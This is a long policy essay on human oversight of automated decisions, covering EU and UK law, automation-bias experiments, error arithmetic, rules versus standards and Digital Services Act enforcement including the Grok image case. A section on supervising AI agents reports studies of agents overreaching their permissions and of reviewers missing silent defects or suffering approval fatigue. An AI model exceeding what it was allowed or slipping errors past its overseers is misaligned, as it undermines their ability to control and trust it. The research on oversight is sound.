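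Uber has appealed the Dutch regulator's fine. It told the Associated Press that it had abandoned the policies years ago and that people now review such decisions (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026).

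In *Automated decisions* (2026), France's regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". If the regulators are right about the facts, this case was easier than the one about Kraków because nobody had to judge whether a review was good enough. The fine is strong evidence that a company takes a large risk by having no reviewer, but much weaker evidence of how thorough a reviewer has to be.

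### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds the word "meaningful", which Article 22 lacked. The Act replaces that article in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The British regulator's older page on the former article, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, gave the test as "no human involvement".

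The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. These regulations could give companies the certainty that the guidance lacks, but a minister could also use them to approve a weak form of review.

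The Act also makes the test less important. A British company may now automate most significant decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed a refusal, because admitting it was automatic usually creates extra duties rather than making the refusal unlawful.

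These safeguards help only people who know about them. In a Dutch survey, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, which would make it easier for lenders to defend full automation. The word "solely" would stay, so a company outside the exceptions would still have to show that its reviewers contributed to the decision.

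### What Article 14 adds

Article 14 of the AI Act avoids the gap because it applies to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, except when lenders use it to detect fraud. The developer has to build in what the overseer needs, or identify measures for the bank to put in place. For a bank's software, the abilities in the article might mean the following:

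| What the overseer must be able to do | In software that recommends refusing loans |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it handles irregular income badly, and see that refusals doubled overnight |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Receive training and reminders that a confident score can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | See which factors produced a score of 0.5 and how it compares with other scores |
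| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approve the loan herself, without needing the software's agreement |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt automatic refusals while the bank investigates |

The developer must provide these "as appropriate and proportionate", so a court would have to decide how much explanation a particular system needs. Stopping the system is a separate power from reversing a result, so an employee could be able to overturn individual refusals but not halt a fault that affects thousands of applicants.

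Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers part of what system design cannot, by separately requiring whoever uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the developer supplied a working override button and a bank forbade its staff to use it, the bank would be at fault.

Article 14's two-person rule for biometric matches is stricter. A shop that wanted to exclude a suspected thief would need two employees to compare the faces, and the second should not simply approve the first employee's answer.

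The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some uses, including credit scoring. The EU's privacy supervisor published a checklist on human intervention in 2026. It wrote the checklist for EU institutions, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to businesses preparing for the Act.

### A loan officer with 200 refusals a day

Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applications and a loan officer has to confirm each refusal. She handles 200 in a seven-hour day, or about one every two minutes. Her screen shows the applicant's score, stated income and a short reason for the refusal. She can send a case to a senior colleague but cannot contact the applicant. Over 20 working days she confirms 3,997 refusals and sends back three. One of the rejected applicants, a self-employed carpenter, sues.

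| Law | Facts the court would need | What follows if the review was a formality |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | What the officer knew, saw and could change; how long she spent on the case; how often she or her colleague overturned refusals; whether an outside agency's score settled the outcome; whether an exception applies | The refusal was solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies. Even then the bank owes safeguards |
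| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same facts about her involvement; how far profiling produced the refusal; any regulations covering such cases; whether the bank used sensitive data; whether it offered the safeguards | Usually lawful if the bank provided the safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | What the software let her understand, override and stop; what instructions the developer gave; whether the bank gave her training, authority and support | The developer, the bank or both may have broken a duty, depending on why she could not review properly |

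The average review time of two minutes would not decide the case under any of these laws. Two minutes may be enough for an applicant who is under age but far too little for a carpenter whose income changes every month. The court should ask for the software's log, which might show that the officer spent four seconds on the carpenter and ten minutes on somebody else.

Her three objections are also hard to judge without knowing how often the software was wrong. If an audit found that 2% of its 4,000 refusals were based on data errors, about 80 would have been wrong, and she would have caught three at most. If the audit found only two mistakes and she had caught both, her record would be excellent. A bank that never measured the error rate would struggle to show that her review was real.

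The reviewer might also have found the error in the carpenter's case but been unable to fix it. Suppose the software had read €30,000 as €3,000 and she sent the case back, but her colleague returned it because the department had missed its target. An EU court could find that she was competent and attentive and still conclude that the review was not meaningful, because neither she nor her colleague could in practice change the result.

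The bank could reorganise the work by giving her the 25 hardest cases a day, with about 17 minutes for each, the full file, and permission to telephone the applicant and approve the loan. The other 175 refusals would be openly automatic. In the EU the bank would need an exception for them, while in Britain it would usually need only to provide the safeguards. She would also have to check a random sample of the 175, since the software might have classed another carpenter's application as easy.

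## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Giving the loan officer more time, the full file and the power to approve loans will achieve little if she can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one. Privacy regulators, Article 14 of the AI Act and the measures discussed in Geneva rely on people catching the machine's errors at least some of the time. Recent experiments with caseworkers, doctors and recruiters suggest that people often can't, although their success varies a lot with the task and with how they receive the machine's advice.

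Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little, and the same reviewer may do both. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the errors that come from automation bias into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. People also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

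*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles from non-profit organisations that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

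The unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, and those with a nearly perfect chatbot got 76%. But on the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the unaided group scored 38%, and seeing the wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers missed questions they would probably have got right alone.

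The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their opinion of its accuracy was 0.04. They reported following it about 70% of the time, and they did not agree with it significantly more often when it was more accurate. They also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%.

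These questions were deliberately difficult, and the caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, which they could do with a real client. The results are therefore better evidence of how well caseworkers judge advice from what they already know than of how well they can check it.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. The gap was 14 points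 after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the doctors used the AI's advice, although they didn't have to. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring the advice. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to notice.

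Experience gives reviewers some protection against a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

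### Choosing whom to hire or lend to

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in the summer of 2023 to test whether oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. Recruiters were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done at adding numbers, and bankers according to how well one of theirs had repaid money.

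About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. But they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

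Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This distinction hardly matters for a law that relies on oversight to prevent discrimination, because the professionals rejected plenty of advice without singling out the discriminatory advice.

The experiment is a limited test of human review because the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same few facts about each applicant. A real reviewer may know something the software doesn't, and in interviews afterwards participants said they were best at judging a candidate's particular situation. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and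 continuous monitoring of outcomes.

People followed a biased AI far more closely in an American experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Without AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates for well-paid jobs, the estimated chance that a participant would pick mostly White candidates was 90%, compared with 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. The advice often swayed even participants who thought it was poor.

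Several differences might explain the gap between 90% and 55%. The American participants were short of time, and Wilson and colleagues had not recruited them as hiring professionals. The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so it was reasonable each time for a participant to break the tie with the AI's advice. The discrimination became visible only when the researchers added up the choices. Even a conscientious recruiter who reviews one application at a time would have the same difficulty seeing it.

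Officials may also accept an algorithm's advice mainly when it confirms what they already believe. In work published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands. They found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, but the 1,345 civil servants in the study did not. The researchers suspect that the civil servants had become more careful after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits. If so, how carefully reviewers check an algorithm's advice may depend partly on recent news.

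### How review can add errors

A reviewer who catches some of the machine's errors can still make the overall results worse. If software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, 50 are wrong and 950 are correct. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors fixes 15 and leaves 35. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, she adds 19 errors. The total is then 54, compared with 50 before her review.

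Errors after review = (machine errors × share missed) + (correct decisions × share wrongly overturned)

She would need to catch 38% of the errors just to break even. The result also depends on how often the software is wrong. The table keeps her two rates the same and changes only the software:

| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
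|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |

At these rates, her review reduces the number of errors only if the software is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. As the software improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. A company that plants errors to test her, as the Dutch regulator suggests, will learn only what share of errors she catches. It also needs to find out how many correct decisions she overturns, perhaps by asking a colleague to re-examine a sample of the decisions she has overturned.

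But counting all errors equally may undervalue her review. If the software's errors deny benefits to families with no other income, while hers give small payments to people who don't qualify, each of the software's errors might be three times as harmful as one of hers. Her review would then reduce the harm from 150 units to 124, which would make it worth having even though the number of errors rose.

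The caseworkers in Los Angeles did worse than this imaginary reviewer on both counts. On the 35 questions where wrong suggestions appeared, they reached the right answer about 19% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and abandoned the suggestion about 27% of the time when it was correct. At those rates, they would turn the 50 errors of a 95% accurate chatbot into nearly 300, but they would have made about 620 working alone. An organisation that compared the combined total with the caseworkers' 620 errors would call the chatbot a success, but if it compared that total with the chatbot's 50, it would want to remove the caseworkers.

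In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI on their own.

Medical trials have given similar results. In a 2024 trial described by *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors using the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Both trials used test cases, so they don't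 establish that a hospital could safely do without the doctor.

### Checking the work of an AI agent

Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to check a long series of actions instead of a single recommendation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied "silent" defects, which are mistakes that leave no obvious sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between.

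Those numbers are small, and the paper treats them as suggestive. They fit the radiologists' experience with ten correct suggestions, and they suggest a problem, since a good agent will usually have been right just before it makes an error. Participants were often very confident after missing a defect, and learning how they had done in the previous round didn't correct this.

People seem to do better when the software stops and asks them about a particular action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered permission prompts approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They stopped the other 60% or so, twice the share that the imaginary reviewer catches. In an initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who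 answered prompts, although only 16 of the 94 were in the rule-writing group.

An experiment lasting less than an hour may overstate how well approval prompts work over months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard "approval fatigue" as a central weakness, because users who see many prompts begin to approve them without looking. But Anthropic's data on its own users suggest that experienced people interrupt agents more often, even though they also approve more actions automatically. Some of them may have stopped reading routine prompts to watch for something more important, so a low rate of refusals does not by itself prove nobody is paying attention.

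### What changes a reviewer's performance

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these experiments gave people poor conditions for reviewing the machine's work. Better design does help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

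The traffic light's rating came from three other language models. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so the light may well be green just when the doctor most needs a warning. These models can probably spot planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

A cheaper method is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the machine's. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. The Dutch regulator suggests doing this with some cases as a test, and a bank could make it routine for difficult ones. It takes more time because reviewers can no longer skip the cases that look easy.

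Explanations are less dependable. They can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. If a loan officer reads that the software refused an applicant because of an income of €3,000, she can check that figure against a payslip in seconds, but she has nothing to check if the explanation is that the applicant "resembles customers who defaulted". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice.

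*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Saving time is useful, but a company could easily mistake the extra confidence for better control.

It is hard to say how much training helps. All the doctors in the two trials with planted errors had received some training, so neither trial compared trained doctors with untrained ones. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a test of unconscious bias before screening candidates shifted some choices by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from people or AI. Those with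 the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but the result is a reason to be cautious about short introductory courses.

Time pressure may matter less than one would expect. Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology specialists in 2024 and found that wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct judgement in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting mistakes worse. The study was small and tested only specialists, so it is weak evidence of how a clerk with two minutes per case would perform.

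Workload and authority are harder to study in a laboratory, where participants have no backlog or supervisor. Researchers were able to study real staff at an American child welfare hotline after a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information from the calls and case records, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked. This is some of the best evidence that human review can work, and it supports the Dutch regulator's view that a reviewer needs facts the software doesn't have.

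Reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong can also leave fewer errors. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions contain 40 of the 50 errors, and the reviewer looks only at those 200, she fixes 12 errors and adds about 3. That leaves 41 errors, compared with 54 when she reviews all 1,000, and she can spend five times as long on each case. Somebody still has to identify the 200 cases, and the software may give its highest confidence scores to some of its worst mistakes.

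### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to a doubtful algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. Without that defence, the agency might have had to improve the algorithm or abandon it.

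Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed, and let the public review its case. Walter (2023) made a similar proposal for the draft AI Act, arguing that regulators should test human oversight and not rely on it where it fails to prevent harm.

The evidence supports Green's demand for testing more than his general pessimism. Reviewers stopped most of the overreaching actions when an agent asked permission, and the hotline staff noticed something wrong with the scores. A ban on relying on human review would lose these benefits and leave applicants with nobody to hear facts that were never in the data. Experiments with fixed test cases couldn't measure that second loss. But an agency that hasn't tested its own reviewers can't know whether they resemble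 the hotline staff or the caseworkers who abandoned their correct answers.

A useless review can also harm the reviewer. In 2019 Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the nearest human protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude had to do so. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and neglected how automation had left them unprepared.

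The loan officer with 200 refusals a day is in a similar position. Her name is on the carpenter's refusal, so the bank can blame her for missing the error. Naming her does not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition unless she was able to do the job. Test results could protect her, because if the bank knew that its reviewers miss four out of five planted errors, it would struggle to argue that she had been unusually careless.

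A bank or agency would need to choose its evidence carefully. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims an AI that drafted follow-up questions. The officials rated it highly, and their questions were much better than those in past records. However, officials in the same trial who worked without the AI did just as well and just as quickly, so surveys and past records alone would have suggested an improvement that the AI had not made. The trial did not test whether officials caught errors, but the same kinds of evidence could mislead an employer about its reviewers.

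Proving automation bias in a lawsuit is even harder when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a court would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and that in hiring, the developer and the employer may have different ideas of fairness. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now. An expert could partly avoid the problem by following the Joint Research Centre's design and having some of the employer's staff decide the same cases without the software. If the unaided staff chose 50 women out of 100 and the reviewers chose 35, the software probably influenced the reviewers, but the court would still have to decide which result was fair.

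## Precise thresholds, open standards and the record of enforcement

Open legal standards can be expensive to apply, as when a court needs an expert and two groups of recruiters to decide one hiring case. Lawmakers could have spent some of that money earlier, on working out a number and writing it into the law. In theory, sharper definitions should make enforcement cheaper and fairer. The EU's record so far only partly supports this, because regulators have made most progress with duties that are easy to check, and some of those duties belong to laws whose central term nobody has defined.

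### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice between rules and standards largely by their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that judges them afterwards. It follows that a rule is worth writing if enough cases will arise:

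Cases needed = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

Suppose a precise test for which AI models the law covers costs €6 million more to write than a general phrase. Lawyers and officials spend €250,000 applying the phrase to each model, but €50,000 applying the test. The test saves €200,000 per model, so the savings cover the extra drafting cost after 30 models.

The EU's compute threshold may not decide many cases. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) puts the number of models above it at around 25. But an open standard also burdens companies that never deal with a regulator. By December 2024, 63 models had reached 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so their developers had reason to check whether they were covered. If those checks count as cases, a precise test is easily worth the effort.

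Rapid technical change makes other precise rules harder to justify. Suppose, using invented figures, that it cost €20 million in laboratory work and consultation to set a precise limit on how much help with a pathogen a model may give. If the limit saved €4 million per dispute and two disputes arose each year, it would take two and a half years to recover that cost, and the limit might be out of date by then. This suggests why the EU set a number for who must comply but none for how much risk may remain.

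Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple, like the compute threshold, or complicated, like the Basel Committee's score for banks. Many complaints about the threshold are about its simplicity. Carey objects that a model below the threshold could still pose a systemic risk if somebody built it into critical infrastructure, while a model above it might pose none. A more complicated rule that counted both compute and users could address this without becoming a standard.

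Annex XIII of the AI Act comes close to such a rule. Its criteria for designating models include a figure of 10,000 registered business users. But as Carey notes, it doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other, or whether a model has to meet all of them. An AI company therefore can't use Annex XIII to work out whether its model will be designated, the way a bank can calculate its own Basel score.

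### The case for precision

The first reason to want precise terms is fair notice. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, and such a company can reasonably ask beforehand what it has to do. Notice also benefits the public because, as Kaplow points out, people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

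Precise terms also limit what officials and companies can decide for themselves. Palumbo argues that systemic-risk duties involve an unusual kind of discretion. Many EU laws require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights, which at least have an established legal meaning. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act add values such as public security, civic discourse and the good of society as a whole, and people disagree about these for political reasons. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, likewise calls the values in the Digital Services Act vaguely defined and contestable.

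A platform might decide that some false but lawful posts endanger an election and show them to fewer people, even though no parliament voted to restrict those posts. The company itself would be weighing users' freedom of expression against civic discourse, and cost may influence its decision.

The legal scholar Martin Husovec reads the Digital Services Act more narrowly, arguing that its risk duties cannot require new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. European courts have not settled the point. Palumbo doubts that the narrow reading would remove the problem, because even a measure meant to be neutral can affect some content more than others. Large platforms already list restrictions on lawful posts in their reports as measures against systemic risk.

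The doctrine that grew out of the Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* judgment might apply here. The judgment limited the powers that EU institutions can hand to private bodies, and later cases extended it to keep political choices for the legislature. Palumbo argues that nobody has yet properly examined either Act against this doctrine, but doesn't claim that either fails it. A reasonable defence of the Acts is that the Commission supervises the companies' choices and courts can review its decisions.

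However, supervision can itself weaken accountability. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect describes companies and the Commission as managing systemic risk together, whereas in Bovens's account of accountability, the actor explains itself to a separate forum. If Commission officials had privately encouraged the platform to limit those posts, an author who complained would not know whose decision it was, and the Commission would be judging a measure it had helped choose.

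Shared definitions would also make evidence easier to compare. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario (2025), as summarised by Hacker and colleagues, describe a "convergence problem" in which experts from different disciplines can each model a systemic risk legitimately, but their models may be incompatible. Neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between these models.

In the election example, a computer scientist might measure how often the platform recommends false posts. A political scientist might study whether the posts changed anyone's vote, and a lawyer might ask whether they interfered with anyone's rights. If the platform recommended the posts very often, but they changed hardly any votes and interfered with no one's rights, it could base its report on whichever finding it preferred.

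Even lawyers may mean different things by a systemic risk to fundamental rights. According to Palumbo, it could mean many violations of individual rights that arise from one large service, or damage to something that everyone's rights depend on, such as a reliable supply of news. A company can estimate the first kind of risk by sampling complaints, but would probably miss the second that way, because no particular person has been wronged.

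A legal definition could end the argument by choosing one method, but that would not make the method correct. Palumbo, drawing on Loi and colleagues, finds no accepted theory of how systemic risk spreads through society. Bank supervisors had clearer mandates and sets of indicators. Until researchers have something similar for platforms and AI, it would be safer for a regulator to require a few common measurements and let companies add their own analysis.

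Carey makes a more basic criticism of the AI Act. Lawmakers did not know what harm the most advanced models might do, so they called the unknown harm "systemic risk" and attached duties to the term. Carey argues that this made uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The compute threshold is based on past models, and any revision will be based on slightly more recent ones, so the rule always lags behind the dangers it is meant to anticipate. Carey calls the threshold an "empty formula", a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

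That is too harsh a description of the threshold, since a company can use it to judge whether it probably has to notify the Commission, but it is fair about what the company has to look for after that. Carey is also right to ask who supplies the missing content. More than a thousand parties took part in producing the Code of Practice, including developers of the models it covers. Since developers have most of the technical expertise, Carey expected them to favour risks they could measure. In the Code's third draft, risks to fundamental rights had already moved to a list for "potential consideration".

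### The case for leaving terms open

Developers can avoid a rule with a precise threshold by staying below it. Carey notes that they may put more computation into running a model and less into training it. The model could then become more capable while its training computation stayed below the 10^25 threshold. A standard based on whether the model was dangerous would be harder to avoid this way.

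A precise rule can also depend on science that later changes. Carey repeats an example from the legal theorists Michael King and Chris Thornhill. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that smaller fish would survive and keep up the stocks. Scientists later questioned this approach because catching the larger fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. Even perfect enforcement of the original rule could have damaged the stock.

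The AI Act separates models from systems, partly for legal certainty, and puts the systemic-risk duties on models. Carey thinks this leaves a gap. A company can build a widely used product on a model with systemic risk and have few duties beyond transparency, unless the product is on the high-risk list. Yet harm will usually reach people through the product. Extending the systemic-risk duties to every such company would close the gap, but Carey accepts that it could overburden small firms.

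Diplomats also use open terms because governments may refuse to sign anything more precise. The September report on autonomous weapons passed by consensus partly because Turkey and Norway could read "control and human judgement" differently. If the chair had insisted on a maximum search area, at least one government would probably have blocked the text.

Defenders of this kind of vagueness can point to terms that states defined later. Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions but does not define the word. Three years later, the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. That definition is still loose, but a court can apply it, and a commander cannot use convenience alone as an excuse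 under it.

This may not happen with human control. An agreed phrase gives states a common text to return to, but governments that like their own reading of it have little reason to clarify it. Until they do, nobody can be clearly in breach, which is much less tolerable in a law that carries fines than in a non-binding report.

### Fines and findings under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms for longer than it has enforced the AI Act's rules on models. It enforces both the Digital Services Act's open-ended duties to manage systemic risk and its narrower, more specific duties. The table shows some of the Commission's main enforcement steps up to February 2026.

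| Date | Company and step | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok promises to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission makes the promise binding | Systemic risk |
| July 2025 | Preliminary finding that Temu did not properly assess the risk of illegal products | Systemic risk |
| October 2025 | Preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok gave researchers too little access to public data | Narrower |
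| December 2025 | X fined €120 million | Narrower |
| January 2026 | Investigation of X over its chatbot Grok | Systemic risk |
| February 2026 | Preliminary finding that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the harm from addictive design | Systemic risk |

The fine against X was the first under the Act. It covered a blue tick that misled users about whether X had verified an account, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches required the Commission to decide what a systemic risk is; an official can, for example, search the archive and see what is missing.

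The Commission had opened its investigation of X in December 2023. The investigation also covered X's handling of illegal content and information manipulation, which both fall under the systemic-risk duties, but those parts were unfinished when the Commission issued the fine two years later. The comparison is useful because the company, the regulator and the starting date were the same, but it does not prove that vague terms caused the delay. Questions about what spreads on a platform also need more evidence, and any decision about speech on X was bound to be politically sensitive.

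TikTok's rewards programme is the best counterexample. TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app, gave users points for watching videos, and the Commission worried that this would be addictive, especially for children. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and had a binding promise from TikTok 105 days later. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without the prior risk assessment the Act requires for features likely to have a critical impact, and a missing assessment is much easier to establish than an inadequate one.

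The case against Temu, an online marketplace, falls somewhere between enforcing a precise threshold and enforcing an open standard. The Commission arranged test purchases and concluded that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal goods, including baby toys and small electronics. It also objected that Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about the industry rather than details about its own marketplace. The Commission could criticise the quality of the assessment without a theory of systemic risk, because under any theory Temu would have to examine the products on its own site.

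The TikTok finding of February 2026, which concerned features such as endless scrolling and automatic play, is a harder test of the open standard. TikTok had tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission thought users could dismiss them too easily. To defend that view, the Commission has to say how much protection is enough, but the Act gives no figure.

### Grok's images

The investigation of Grok, which xAI developed and X built into its platform, shows how the choice of definition affects a case. Around the end of 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses, and X spread the resulting images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted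 image generation to paying users and later said it had blocked such edits of real people.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding them.

The Act's list of systemic risks fits the case well. It names illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors, so the Commission does not need to prove that the images threatened a "system". X has more room to argue that it did enough to reduce the risk, since it could say that it reacted within weeks. If the report was missing, that would again be the simplest breach to prove.

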